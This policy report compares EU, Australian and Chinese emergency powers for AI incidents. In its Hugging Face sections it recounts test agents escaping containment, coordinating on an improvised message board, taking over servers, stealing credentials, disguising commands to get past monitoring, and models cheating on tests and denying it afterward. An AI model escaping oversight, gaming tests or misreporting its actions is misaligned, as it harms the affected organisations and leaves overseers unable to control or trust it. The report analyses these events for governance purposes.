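The AI Office sent its first information requests within a month of gaining its powers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

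One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how the developers monitor their models' use. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

The Commission also wanted details of the summer's intrusions, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered three other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control, but there is no public record of the panel issuing an alert.

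In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission isn't publicly known to have ordered an interim measure or asked any developer to withdraw a model.

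The EU may not have jurisdiction over the intrusions under the AI Act. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, and lawyers have argued that the exemption covers these cases. A Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The official's reading makes practical sense, since an agent that breaks into a real company is no longer only being tested. But a court could disagree, and the EU might not find out until the middle of an emergency.

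### Why orders to data centres stay national

The Commission's powers under the AI Act apply to the developer. If the Commission wanted a data centre to isolate some servers, it would have to rely on national authorities, whose powers come from two EU directives from 2022. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own legislation.

The NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity at hospitals, cloud companies, data centres and other important organisations. National authorities can give the most important of them binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. The authority responsible for a cloud or data-centre company is normally in the country where the company has its main EU establishment, which may not be where its servers are. The country with the servers can act if that authority asks for help.

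The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers a wider range of hazards, including floods and sabotage. It would be of little use against a data centre because it exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties, to avoid overlapping with NIS2.

The division makes some sense. A developer sells the same model across the EU, so 27 separate decisions would be wasteful. Closing a data centre affects its neighbours and local customers, and may require the police and the local grid company. The EU treaties also leave national security to the member states. The Commission's action plan of July 2026 on cybersecurity and AI doesn't appear to change this. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the EU should "harness and focus existing capabilities, networks and the legal framework" (European Commission, 2026).

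### A faulty model in three countries' hospitals

Suppose a French software firm sells a diagnostic tool to hospitals in France, Spain and Poland. The tool uses an American developer's model, which runs in a German data centre. The cloud company that operates the data centre has its main EU establishment in Ireland. After an update, the model starts missing tumours and strokes, and the hospitals have to send patients elsewhere.

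| Who receives the order | Who can give it | What the order could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Health or cybersecurity authorities in France, Spain and Poland | Stop the hospitals using the tool |
| Software firm | Medical-device authorities in the same three countries | Restrict or withdraw the tool in that country |
| Cloud company | Ireland's cybersecurity authority, or Germany's at Ireland's request | Isolate the servers |
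| Developer | The Commission | Restrict or withdraw the model throughout the EU |

The medical-device authorities would probably act first, because the tool is very likely a medical device and they can withdraw an unsafe device whoever made the model inside it. They would have to use medical-device law, because the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products don't apply until August 2028. Their orders would protect these hospitals but leave the model available to every other product that uses it.

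The Irish authority would have a weak case, since the cloud company's systems are working normally and nobody has broken into them. The Commission might also struggle to show that the developer had broken the Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the large-scale harms that developers must address include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and misread scans don't clearly fit any of these.

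The Commission would have a much better case if the model were an agent that had broken into the hospitals' networks, because cyberattacks and loss of control are both on the list. National cybersecurity authorities could order the hospitals to disconnect affected systems while the Commission dealt with the developer. But a withdrawal would only stop the developer from offering the model in the EU. The developer could keep running it on the German servers for American customers, and the agent could still reach the hospitals over the internet.

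### Whether product law is fast enough

Supporters of the AI Act can point out that it gives the Commission power over the company with the most precise controls over the model, and that the Commission can act even if the harm doesn't involve a bank or a hospital. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". She wants the Commission to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. A regulator that has already examined a model would find it easier to justify an urgent order.

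Others doubt that the Commission can keep up. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face intrusion with "silence". The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the intrusions and was still reading their replies about two months later, in December. By contrast, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the American order.

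That comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission was investigating past incidents and had no dangerous model to stop. Its interim power could be nearly as fast as the American order. But the Commission would have to find an apparent breach of the Act within hours, with a small staff, and rely on a power that no court has examined. It would also probably be acting against an American company. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to make it pay "a very big price".

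## The Hugging Face intrusion and how AI incidents differ from other crises

A minister can't use any of these powers until someone notices the harm and works out whose model is causing it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, doing both took nine days. Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside research group each published an account, so the case gives unusually good evidence of what a government would face.

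### From the first alert to the shutdown

OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and the other was a very persistent research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards and thought it had sealed the test off from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Agents working on those 198 tasks were the most likely to look for another way to get a passing score.

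The best figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

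| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to a hacking test and the agents' first message board. They let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After a server fails, staff find that agents have taken control of it. They rebuild it and resume testing on 7 July. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board. |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's systems. |
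| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it. |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI reveals agents attacking the company's own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The count starts two days before OpenAI's dates for the break-in, probably because it includes what the agents did beforehand on an outside service.

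Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring, but tracing it to OpenAI was partly luck. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The agents' last action came after Hugging Face's security team cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. But many of the agents' test runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, so the attack may have been ending anyway. OpenAI continued its tests, and on 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material left over from the earlier attacks to regain control of one of OpenAI's servers.

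### What governments did

Governments did very little while the attack was happening. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI before OpenAI made the connection, according to Fortune (2026). On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published on 31 July. Soares reported that American lawmakers proposed requiring developers to build a way to shut down their models.

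Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that no federal rule required OpenAI to report the incident, and that it was probably too minor to trigger the state reporting laws. The public therefore had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

It would not have been obvious who should receive an emergency direction. Hugging Face's own systems were already safe when it announced the attack, and OpenAI didn't know for three more days that it had anything to stop.

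### Speed, compared with a flood

Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours, over a weekend, to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. An Australian minister who gave a company the normal 24 hours to comment on a draft action direction would have been too late to prevent this.

A flash flood can be just as quick, but forecasters can often see the rain coming, and maps show roughly where the water will go. The agents' next move was much harder to predict because they tried many routes at once and posted the successful ones for others to copy.

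AI also speeds up the defence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a test if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Ministers will rarely be able to act that quickly, so a company will nearly always make the first attempt to stop a model.

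### Hidden onset, compared with a pandemic

The Hugging Face intrusion was fairly similar to a new disease, which can spread for weeks while doctors mistake it for something ordinary. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in May. The company missed several warning signs before the attack, including a June alert that staff investigated and judged safe to leave, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

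The evidence of an AI incident may exist only in the developer's logs, unread until something else goes wrong, whereas a pandemic eventually fills hospitals and laboratories in any country can test a sample. The Medicare intrusion was discovered only through a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack. At the end of July, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Those tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI's agents also took over a disused German wiki in the spring to exchange messages. OpenAI has since reported this to the European Commission, but the Commission won't say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

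The logs may not be reliable either. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors rely on. It is hard to reconcile the two accounts, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. Asking the model is no substitute for good logs. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models rarely admitted to cheating on its tests when questioned afterwards, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*

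Late discovery isn't inevitable, though. OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is made in hindsight, but it suggests that some of the delay came from the company's limited monitoring.

### Misuse or malfunction, compared with ransomware

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the ransom note makes it obvious that a crime has taken place, even if the police never find the criminals. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, it knew that an AI system had carried it out, but not which model was involved or that no human had ordered it. It suggested that the attacker was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, but both suggestions were wrong.

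For the first few hours, an AI incident resembles a ransomware attack, because the victim disconnects machines and changes passwords whoever is responsible. The comparison fails when a government has to decide whom to order to act, since that depends on the cause. Closing an account may be enough if criminals are misusing a commercial model, but if the model is malfunctioning, the developer has to stop it everywhere it could do the same thing. Some powers also depend on the cause. The American grid-security power, for example, covers electronic attacks only if they are malicious.

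Even after identifying the culprit, investigators disagreed about its aim. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. An official trying to predict the next target would want to know which explanation was right. Covino and colleagues expect attribution to get harder as open-weight models become more capable.

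### Relying on the developer, compared with a blackout

In a blackout, a government also depends on the grid operator for information and repairs. But everyone can see the lights are out, and an energy regulator has engineers who understand power networks. In July, Hugging Face could reconstruct what happened on its own machines, but only OpenAI had the full transcripts of what the agents did and why.

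METR's investigation was the main outside check, and OpenAI controlled much of it. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR's team had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. It acknowledged considering its relationship with AI companies when editing the report, but it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations with deeper access, which could take weeks or months. Such investigations would help prevent the next incident but would be too slow to guide an emergency direction.

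The government would also have needed OpenAI to stop the agents, and OpenAI had difficulty doing so. It began containing them on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. If a minister had ordered OpenAI to stop every version on 20 July, the company would have needed nine days to comply, even if it had cooperated fully.

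### One model in many sectors, compared with a software outage

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. A failure in a widely used AI model could similarly disrupt many organisations at once. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence for this, because the model mainly responsible was never on sale and OpenAI reported no effect on its products. The sudden withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 is stronger evidence, because it affected cloud companies, programmers and a legal software firm within hours.

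The comparison works less well when a model is running but behaving badly, because the same model can behave differently in each product. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the systems around them could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A model that is breaking into banks through one product might therefore be reading hospital scans safely through another. It is obvious when a computer has crashed, but a minister couldn't tell from the attacks on banks whether the hospital should disconnect the model too.

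### Borders, compared with floods and pandemics

A flood affects a limited area, so a government can declare an emergency there and send help from elsewhere. A pandemic crosses borders, but it generally travels with people, so closing an airport can slow it. OpenAI's agents reached an Australian government website and a German wiki without anyone travelling. On the way to Hugging Face, they also used an account at another technology company and an application running on a third company's cloud service.

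The location of the machines still matters. The models behind the July attack ran on OpenAI's own systems, so shutting them down there could stop the agents everywhere. An affected country had to rely on OpenAI, or on the government with power over the company, to do this.

### An incident with nothing breached

Security specialists usually define a cyber incident as a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone sees information they shouldn't, changes something they shouldn't, or stops a system from working. The Hugging Face attack qualifies because the agents copied private data and altered the company's systems.

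The first message board is harder to classify. The agents built it with login details that OpenAI had given them, and they didn't need to exploit a security flaw. They stole nothing, and the server kept running. Yet the board was probably the most important warning of what was coming. OpenAI now accepts that this sort of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

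The other technology company is a similar case. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had affected the company's data or systems beyond using one customer's account. But the agents had stored stolen credentials and attack tools in that account, so the attack involved the company even though it had almost nothing to report.

A chatbot can recommend unsafe doses of medicine without any breach, so powers tied to cyber incidents, such as Australia's intervention requests and Singapore's emergency measures, are poorly suited to that harm.

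A much broader definition would soon give regulators more reports than they could read if it counted every attempt by a model to cheat. AISI found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat, for instance by looking up answers online when this was forbidden. One model tried to hack the institute's testing systems, though it did no damage. Legislators could limit the definition to serious harm and near misses, but in an emergency officials would find those much harder to judge than whether someone had stolen a password.

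### Copied and open-weight models

Hugging Face investigated the attack with a model that no other company could have switched off. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own machines. If a government had ordered Zhipu to withdraw GLM-5.2 that week, Hugging Face's copy would have kept working.

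An attacker's copy would have kept working too. A platform such as Hugging Face can remove the download page, which would slow the spread of new copies. But nobody has a complete list of who already holds the weights, and some holders will have modified the model and renamed it. Each holder can delete only their own copy, so no single party can comply with an order to stop the model.

Stolen weights create the same difficulty, although there may be only one thief to find. After the July attack, OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and removed the other available copies. This works only if every copy is still inside the company.

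Ransomware is the closest comparison. An order to the programmer who wrote it does not stop gangs from using the copies they already have, so governments rely on arresting gang members, seizing servers and helping potential victims protect themselves. But large models need far more computing power than ransomware, so officials have fewer places to search.

The attack also renewed the argument about whether companies should release powerful open-weight models. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) describes an Nvidia-led alliance that argues defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open models might help attackers more than defenders in some cases, and that developers should test for this before release.

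Nvidia is right that Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work. But a commercial developer could have approved Hugging Face for less restricted access before the attack, as OpenAI did afterward, although Hugging Face would then have had to send stolen credentials and other sensitive records to an outside company. Amodei's point about timing matters most for emergency powers, because once the weights are public, no order to the developer can undo the release.

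### Whether existing cyber teams can cope

Many security professionals see the July attack as a familiar problem with a new kind of intruder. Elastic, which sells software for detecting attacks, argues that the agents followed a well-known path and that its existing products already monitor for each stage. Hugging Face also responded in a conventional way, by fixing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing its passwords and access keys. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts much of the blame on OpenAI's monitoring and management, which a well-run security team knows how to improve.

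This view is largely right about the victims. Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. In Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), former officials said that ageing systems and contractors could let similar accidents into government networks. Agencies already have good reasons to fix those weaknesses, since human hackers use them too.

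It is much less convincing about the source of the attack. OpenAI's security staff treated the June and July alerts as a cyber problem. They rebuilt the server and closed the routes they had found, but did not change the model, whose training had sometimes rewarded it for getting round restrictions. The agents were back on the internet about a day after testing resumed. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) as of security. It now plans to involve alignment and training specialists in its response to such incidents, but few ordinary cyber teams have these specialists.

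The attack also began in a hacking test, where a break-in is the most likely thing to go wrong, so it tells us little about how well a cyber team would handle a chatbot that was poisoning people. Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to respond because it had AI specialists on staff and enough hardware to run a large model when the commercial ones refused its requests. A regional hospital would probably have lacked both the specialists and the hardware.

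## The crisis plans Australia and China already have

A crisis plan sets out in advance which minister takes charge and whom to call when an incident is too much for a hospital or a technology company to handle alone. Unlike a legal power, such as an action direction, a plan doesn't bind anyone outside the government, so a minister with only a plan can ask OpenAI to withdraw a model but can't order it to. A plan is still useful when the government has the legal power, because without one it may lose the first day working out whose job it is to use that power.

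Australia has a detailed national plan that doesn't list AI among its hazards. China's national plan mentions AI only briefly. The detailed guidance is in a separate, non-binding document for AI companies.

### How Australia decides who leads

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024), or AGCMF, is a policy, not a law. It covers 14 hazards, including natural disasters, disease outbreaks, terrorism, energy shortages, space weather and cyber incidents. Each hazard has a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official who runs the response day to day. In a gas shortage, for example, the energy minister would lead and the energy department would coordinate.

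The last hazard on the list is a "novel or ambiguous" one, which nobody anticipated and no existing plan can deal with. The emergency management minister leads by default, and the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) coordinates, until the government agrees on someone more suitable. Whatever the hazard, the Prime Minister normally leads at the highest of the framework's four tiers of coordination, which covers extreme and catastrophic crises.

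Leading a response doesn't give a minister new legal powers. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says ministers keep the statutory powers they already have. If the health minister were leading the response to a dangerous medical chatbot, only the minister responsible for the SOCI Act could authorise an action direction, and only if the Act's conditions were met.

Most of the coordination happens in the National Coordination Mechanism (NCM), a series of meetings that NEMA chairs. It brings federal and state officials together with companies and charities. *Criticality of Emergency Communications* (Buffone, 2024) calls it the centre of the AGCMF. *Coordinating Australia's Response to Natural Disasters and National Crises* (Homeland Security News Wire) traces the NCM to discussions in the two years before COVID-19. Officials worked through catastrophic natural disasters with energy,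 logistics and grocery companies, and found that the existing arrangements couldn't cope with how much the sectors depended on each other. During the pandemic, the NCM met more than 100 times to deal with non-medical problems such as food supply and freight.

The same format would suit a failing AI model, which might affect hospitals and banks on the same day. NEMA could put the developer, the cloud company and the affected hospitals on one call. But the AGCMF can't require a developer in California to join the call or share its logs.

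The cyber security minister leads on cyber incidents, and the Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Cyber Response Plan* sets out the response. The government released the plan in June 2025 with a new fourth tier for a "nationally catastrophic incident" (The Strategist, *Preparing for cyberattacks is good; preventing them is better*, 2025).

### What the Auditor-General found

The Auditor-General examined the AGCMF in October 2024, a month after the government had rewritten it. The Australian National Audit Office's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024) called the new version "largely appropriate" and found its roles clearer than before. The audit covered the framework's design, but not how well agencies had responded to real crises or whether they had followed their own plans.

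Several of its findings would matter in an AI incident. Before the review that led to the rewrite, nobody had made a structured assessment of whether the government's systems were ready. As of July 2024, agencies hadn't updated 32 per cent of the publicly available national plans in the previous three years, so those plans predate ChatGPT. The government had set up a reserve of public servants for emergencies, but they had general skills, and the earlier review had found a shortage of people qualified for crisis roles. Generalists could do administrative work, but they probably couldn't judge whether a developer's account of its own model was believable.

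NEMA runs two national exercises a year, and the Australian National Audit Office found that they were mostly about natural disasters. Since 2022 they have included complications such as mass power failures and broken supply chains. NEMA agreed that future exercises would consider other hazards too. There is no public record of a national exercise focused on a misbehaving AI model.

### The commitment in the National AI Plan

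In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government said it was preparing for "any potential AI-related incident" and examining how the AGCMF would deal with harm caused by AI. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, quotes this commitment. The article first appeared in The Strategist in February 2026 as *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too*. The government promised to consider where AI belongs in the framework, but it did not promise to add AI as a hazard or write a plan for it.

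By early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had done either. The latest known edition of the AGCMF dates from September 2025, before the National AI Plan, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes its changes as "minor administrative updates". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises the rapid review of the Medicare intrusion, doesn't mention any change to the framework. The government doesn't publish all of its national plans, so an unpublished AI plan could exist.

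Adding a hazard to the plan wouldn't require a new law. The government added cyber incidents in 2023, after a review of past crises found that roles were unclear, and a deputy secretary approved the 2025 edition. Procedure is therefore unlikely to explain the delay.

Grundy and Sadler worry that an AI crisis would be treated as a cyber incident if it had no plan of its own. The AGCMF defines a cyber incident by its potential effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. Grundy and Sadler think this definition doesn't fit a model that guides someone through making a biological weapon, or one that escapes its operator's control and copies itself.

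The first example is convincing because the model and every other computer involved could be working normally. The second is weaker because a model that copied itself onto other people's servers would be altering systems without permission, which is an ordinary cyber incident regardless of why the model did it. The cyber label was also reasonable for the Medicare intrusion, which the government's rapid review calls an "AI-driven cyber incident" in its title.

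But the right label didn't lead to a quick response in that case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the news took nine days after OpenAI's email to reach the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. The AGCMF puts the coordinator in charge of a cyber crisis.

### What China's plan covers

In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. A government white paper on national security then promised "rapid, effective response" to risks from new technologies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes both statements and argues that the authorities are concerned about catastrophes as well as faulty software.

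The paper's main evidence is China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. The paper defines a catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

The words they quote don't prove that much. AI security is on a list of areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", but the list doesn't specify how serious AI incidents might be or who should respond. The Chinese term for security, *anquan*, also means safety, and could cover anything from leaked data to a model that nobody can control. Grundy and Sadler go further than Zhang and colleagues when they write that the plan lists AI security as a potential national disaster.

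The AI Safety Governance Framework provides better evidence. TC260, a national standards committee, published this separate guidance document jointly with China's cyber emergency team. The framework names weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks of AI, and its 2025 update made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

### The guide for AI companies

In September 2025, TC260 issued a guide, drafted in December 2024, that details how companies providing generative AI services should respond to emergencies. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. China's Emergency Response Law also uses four levels, from "general" up to "especially major", for natural disasters, accidents and disease outbreaks.

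The guide then follows the four phases that Chinese officials already use for other emergencies:

1. Prevention and preparedness: the company invests in its emergency arrangements before anything goes wrong.
2. Monitoring and early warning: it looks for trouble continuously, preferably with automated checks on what users type and what the model answers.
3. Response and rescue: it acts quickly once it has identified an emergency.
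4. Recovery and reconstruction: it assesses how well it responded.

A company that followed this advice might have caught the OpenAI agents' break-ins sooner, since OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only by reviewing old records. Grundy and Sadler want Australia to follow China's lead and stop relying on cyber arrangements, but the ten categories in China's own guide come from a 2023 national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. The guide also adds some problems specific to AI, such as someone tampering with a model or hiding a backdoor in it.

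### What companies in China must do

Neither the guide nor the governance framework is binding. The National Emergency Response Plan directs officials rather than companies. Another standard, from April 2025, covers 31 kinds of risk and calls for companies to be able to respond quickly to emergencies, but compliance is voluntary. In December 2024, seventeen leading companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, voluntarily promised to test their models and fix security problems promptly.

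China's binding rules for companies mostly apply before a model is released. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment. Chinese officials would therefore already know whom to contact in an emergency, which Australian officials might not.

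The Interim Measures also include something close to an emergency power. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user breaking the law must act against that user, for example by suspending the account, and report the matter to the authorities. Article 21 lets regulators order a provider to suspend its service if the provider has seriously broken the rules or refuses to correct a breach. Like the European Union's interim measures, this power to suspend a service depends on the provider having done something wrong.

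Little is known about how this works in practice, and there is no public record of Chinese authorities using the guide in a real AI emergency. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute tested 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two high risk, partly out of concern that they could help amateurs produce working attacks.

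Zhang and colleagues describe China's preparations as underdeveloped and concede that existing rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They propose testing models for dangerous abilities in advance, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. An emergency direction is much more like a fire escape, and their case for prevention is not evidence that China has good emergency powers.

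### Is China the only country with a plan?

China has a general emergency plan that mentions AI, and a voluntary guide for companies on responding to an AI crisis. Zhang and colleagues don't describe either as a dedicated national plan like the one Australia has for cyber incidents. Grundy and Sadler wrote in February 2026 that China was the only country with a national-level plan for responding to an AI crisis, which is true only if "plan" is defined broadly.

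If the definition of a crisis plan is loose enough to include China's, Australia has a partial plan too. The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF) covers "technology-caused" crises and has a default leader for anything unexpected, so an Australian AI crisis would have someone in charge. The United States was also moving in this direction. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the federal government's playbooks for cyber incidents, though this was only a commitment to revise the playbooks and not yet a crisis plan.

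China seems to have gone further than Australia in naming AI at the national level and writing down what companies should do. It is much harder to show that no other country has done the same, because governments keep some crisis plans secret.

### A biological weapon in both countries

Suppose a man in Brisbane gets around the safeguards on a foreign developer's chatbot and uses it for several weeks to learn how to grow a dangerous virus. The developer notices and calls the Australian police.

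Queensland's police and health services would respond first, because the states are responsible for incidents in their own territory. The federal lead would depend on what officials thought was happening, under the hazard list that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet maintains.

| What officials believe | Lead minister | National plan |
|---|---|---|
| He has a political, religious or ideological cause | Home Affairs | Counter-terrorism |
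| He has a personal grudge | Home Affairs | Domestic security |
| People are ill and nobody knows why | Health | Health emergencies |
| The disease is spreading among cattle | Agriculture | Biosecurity |
| The attack is overseas and affects Australians | Foreign Affairs | International crises |
| No existing plan fits | Emergency Management, by default | None |

The AGCMF allows the lead department to change during a crisis. If an unexplained outbreak turned out to be terrorism, coordination would pass from the health department to Home Affairs, although the health department would continue to treat it as a health problem. Australia therefore has plausible leaders for the incident, so the absence of AI from the list of hazards is less serious here than Grundy and Sadler suggest.

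None of these leaders would clearly have the power to stop the model. The police could arrest the man and search his house, and the developer could close his account without an order, but he might already have posted his method for getting around the safeguards. If the developer refused to withdraw the model while it fixed the weakness, the government couldn't use Part 3A of the SOCI Act unless the incident had affected, or was likely to affect, a critical infrastructure asset such as a hospital, and people might already be ill by then.

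It is less clear who would lead if the man were in Shanghai and using a Chinese chatbot. Under the Emergency Response Law, local government normally takes charge first, and the State Council, led by the Premier, directs the response to an "especially major" emergency. In a less serious emergency, the police would probably deal with the man, the health authorities with any outbreak, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates generative AI services, with the developer. TC260, a standards committee, can advise the developer but can't put one ministry in charge of the others.

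China's regulators would have more power to stop the service. The developer would have to act against the man once it discovered what he was doing, and regulators could order it to suspend the chatbot if it had seriously broken the rules. They would have much less control if he had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on his own computer.

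## What a national AI crisis plan has to settle

During an incident, officials have little time to work out who is in charge or whom to call. A crisis plan settles those questions beforehand, and writing one also shows which legal powers the government would need but lacks. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) compares the task to planning for terrorism or a pandemic, because experts in those fields also prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. The main proposals all call for governments to prepare, but they differ on what counts as a crisis and how much of the response should be automatic.

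### Deciding that a crisis has begun

In The Strategist, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler define an AI crisis as a threat to public safety or national security that involves a frontier AI system. This covers someone who uses a frontier chatbot to learn how to grow a virus. It also covers a health chatbot that recommends unsafe doses, but only if it runs on a frontier model. It would make more sense to define a crisis by the harm, because patients would be just as ill if the chatbot ran on an older, cheaper model.

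Other proposals focus on loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed report from the research organisation RAND, considers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. It found no clear thresholds for when such a case should trigger an emergency response. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds that policymakers lack a shared practical understanding of "loss of control". Gruetzemacher uses a very narrow definition, in which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. A plan based on loss of control would not cover the health chatbot, because its developer could switch it off at any time.

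The next decision is whether a person has to declare the crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, proposes that emergency powers become available automatically under conditions defined in advance. This would save time, but false alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose a government checks 20 models every day, or 7,300 times a year, and one check in 1,000 raises a false alarm. That makes about seven false alarms a year, or about 15 for each real emergency if one happens every two years. A rule that withdrew the model after every alarm would nearly always do so by mistake.

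The plan would work better with two stages. In the first, a credible report that a model had broken into a hospital's computer systems would automatically bring the developer, the host and the government's experts together on a call. A false alarm would take up only about an hour of their time. In the second, a minister would have to declare a crisis before anyone could use compulsory powers. The plan should name a deputy in case the minister can't be reached.

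### Who diagnoses and who decides

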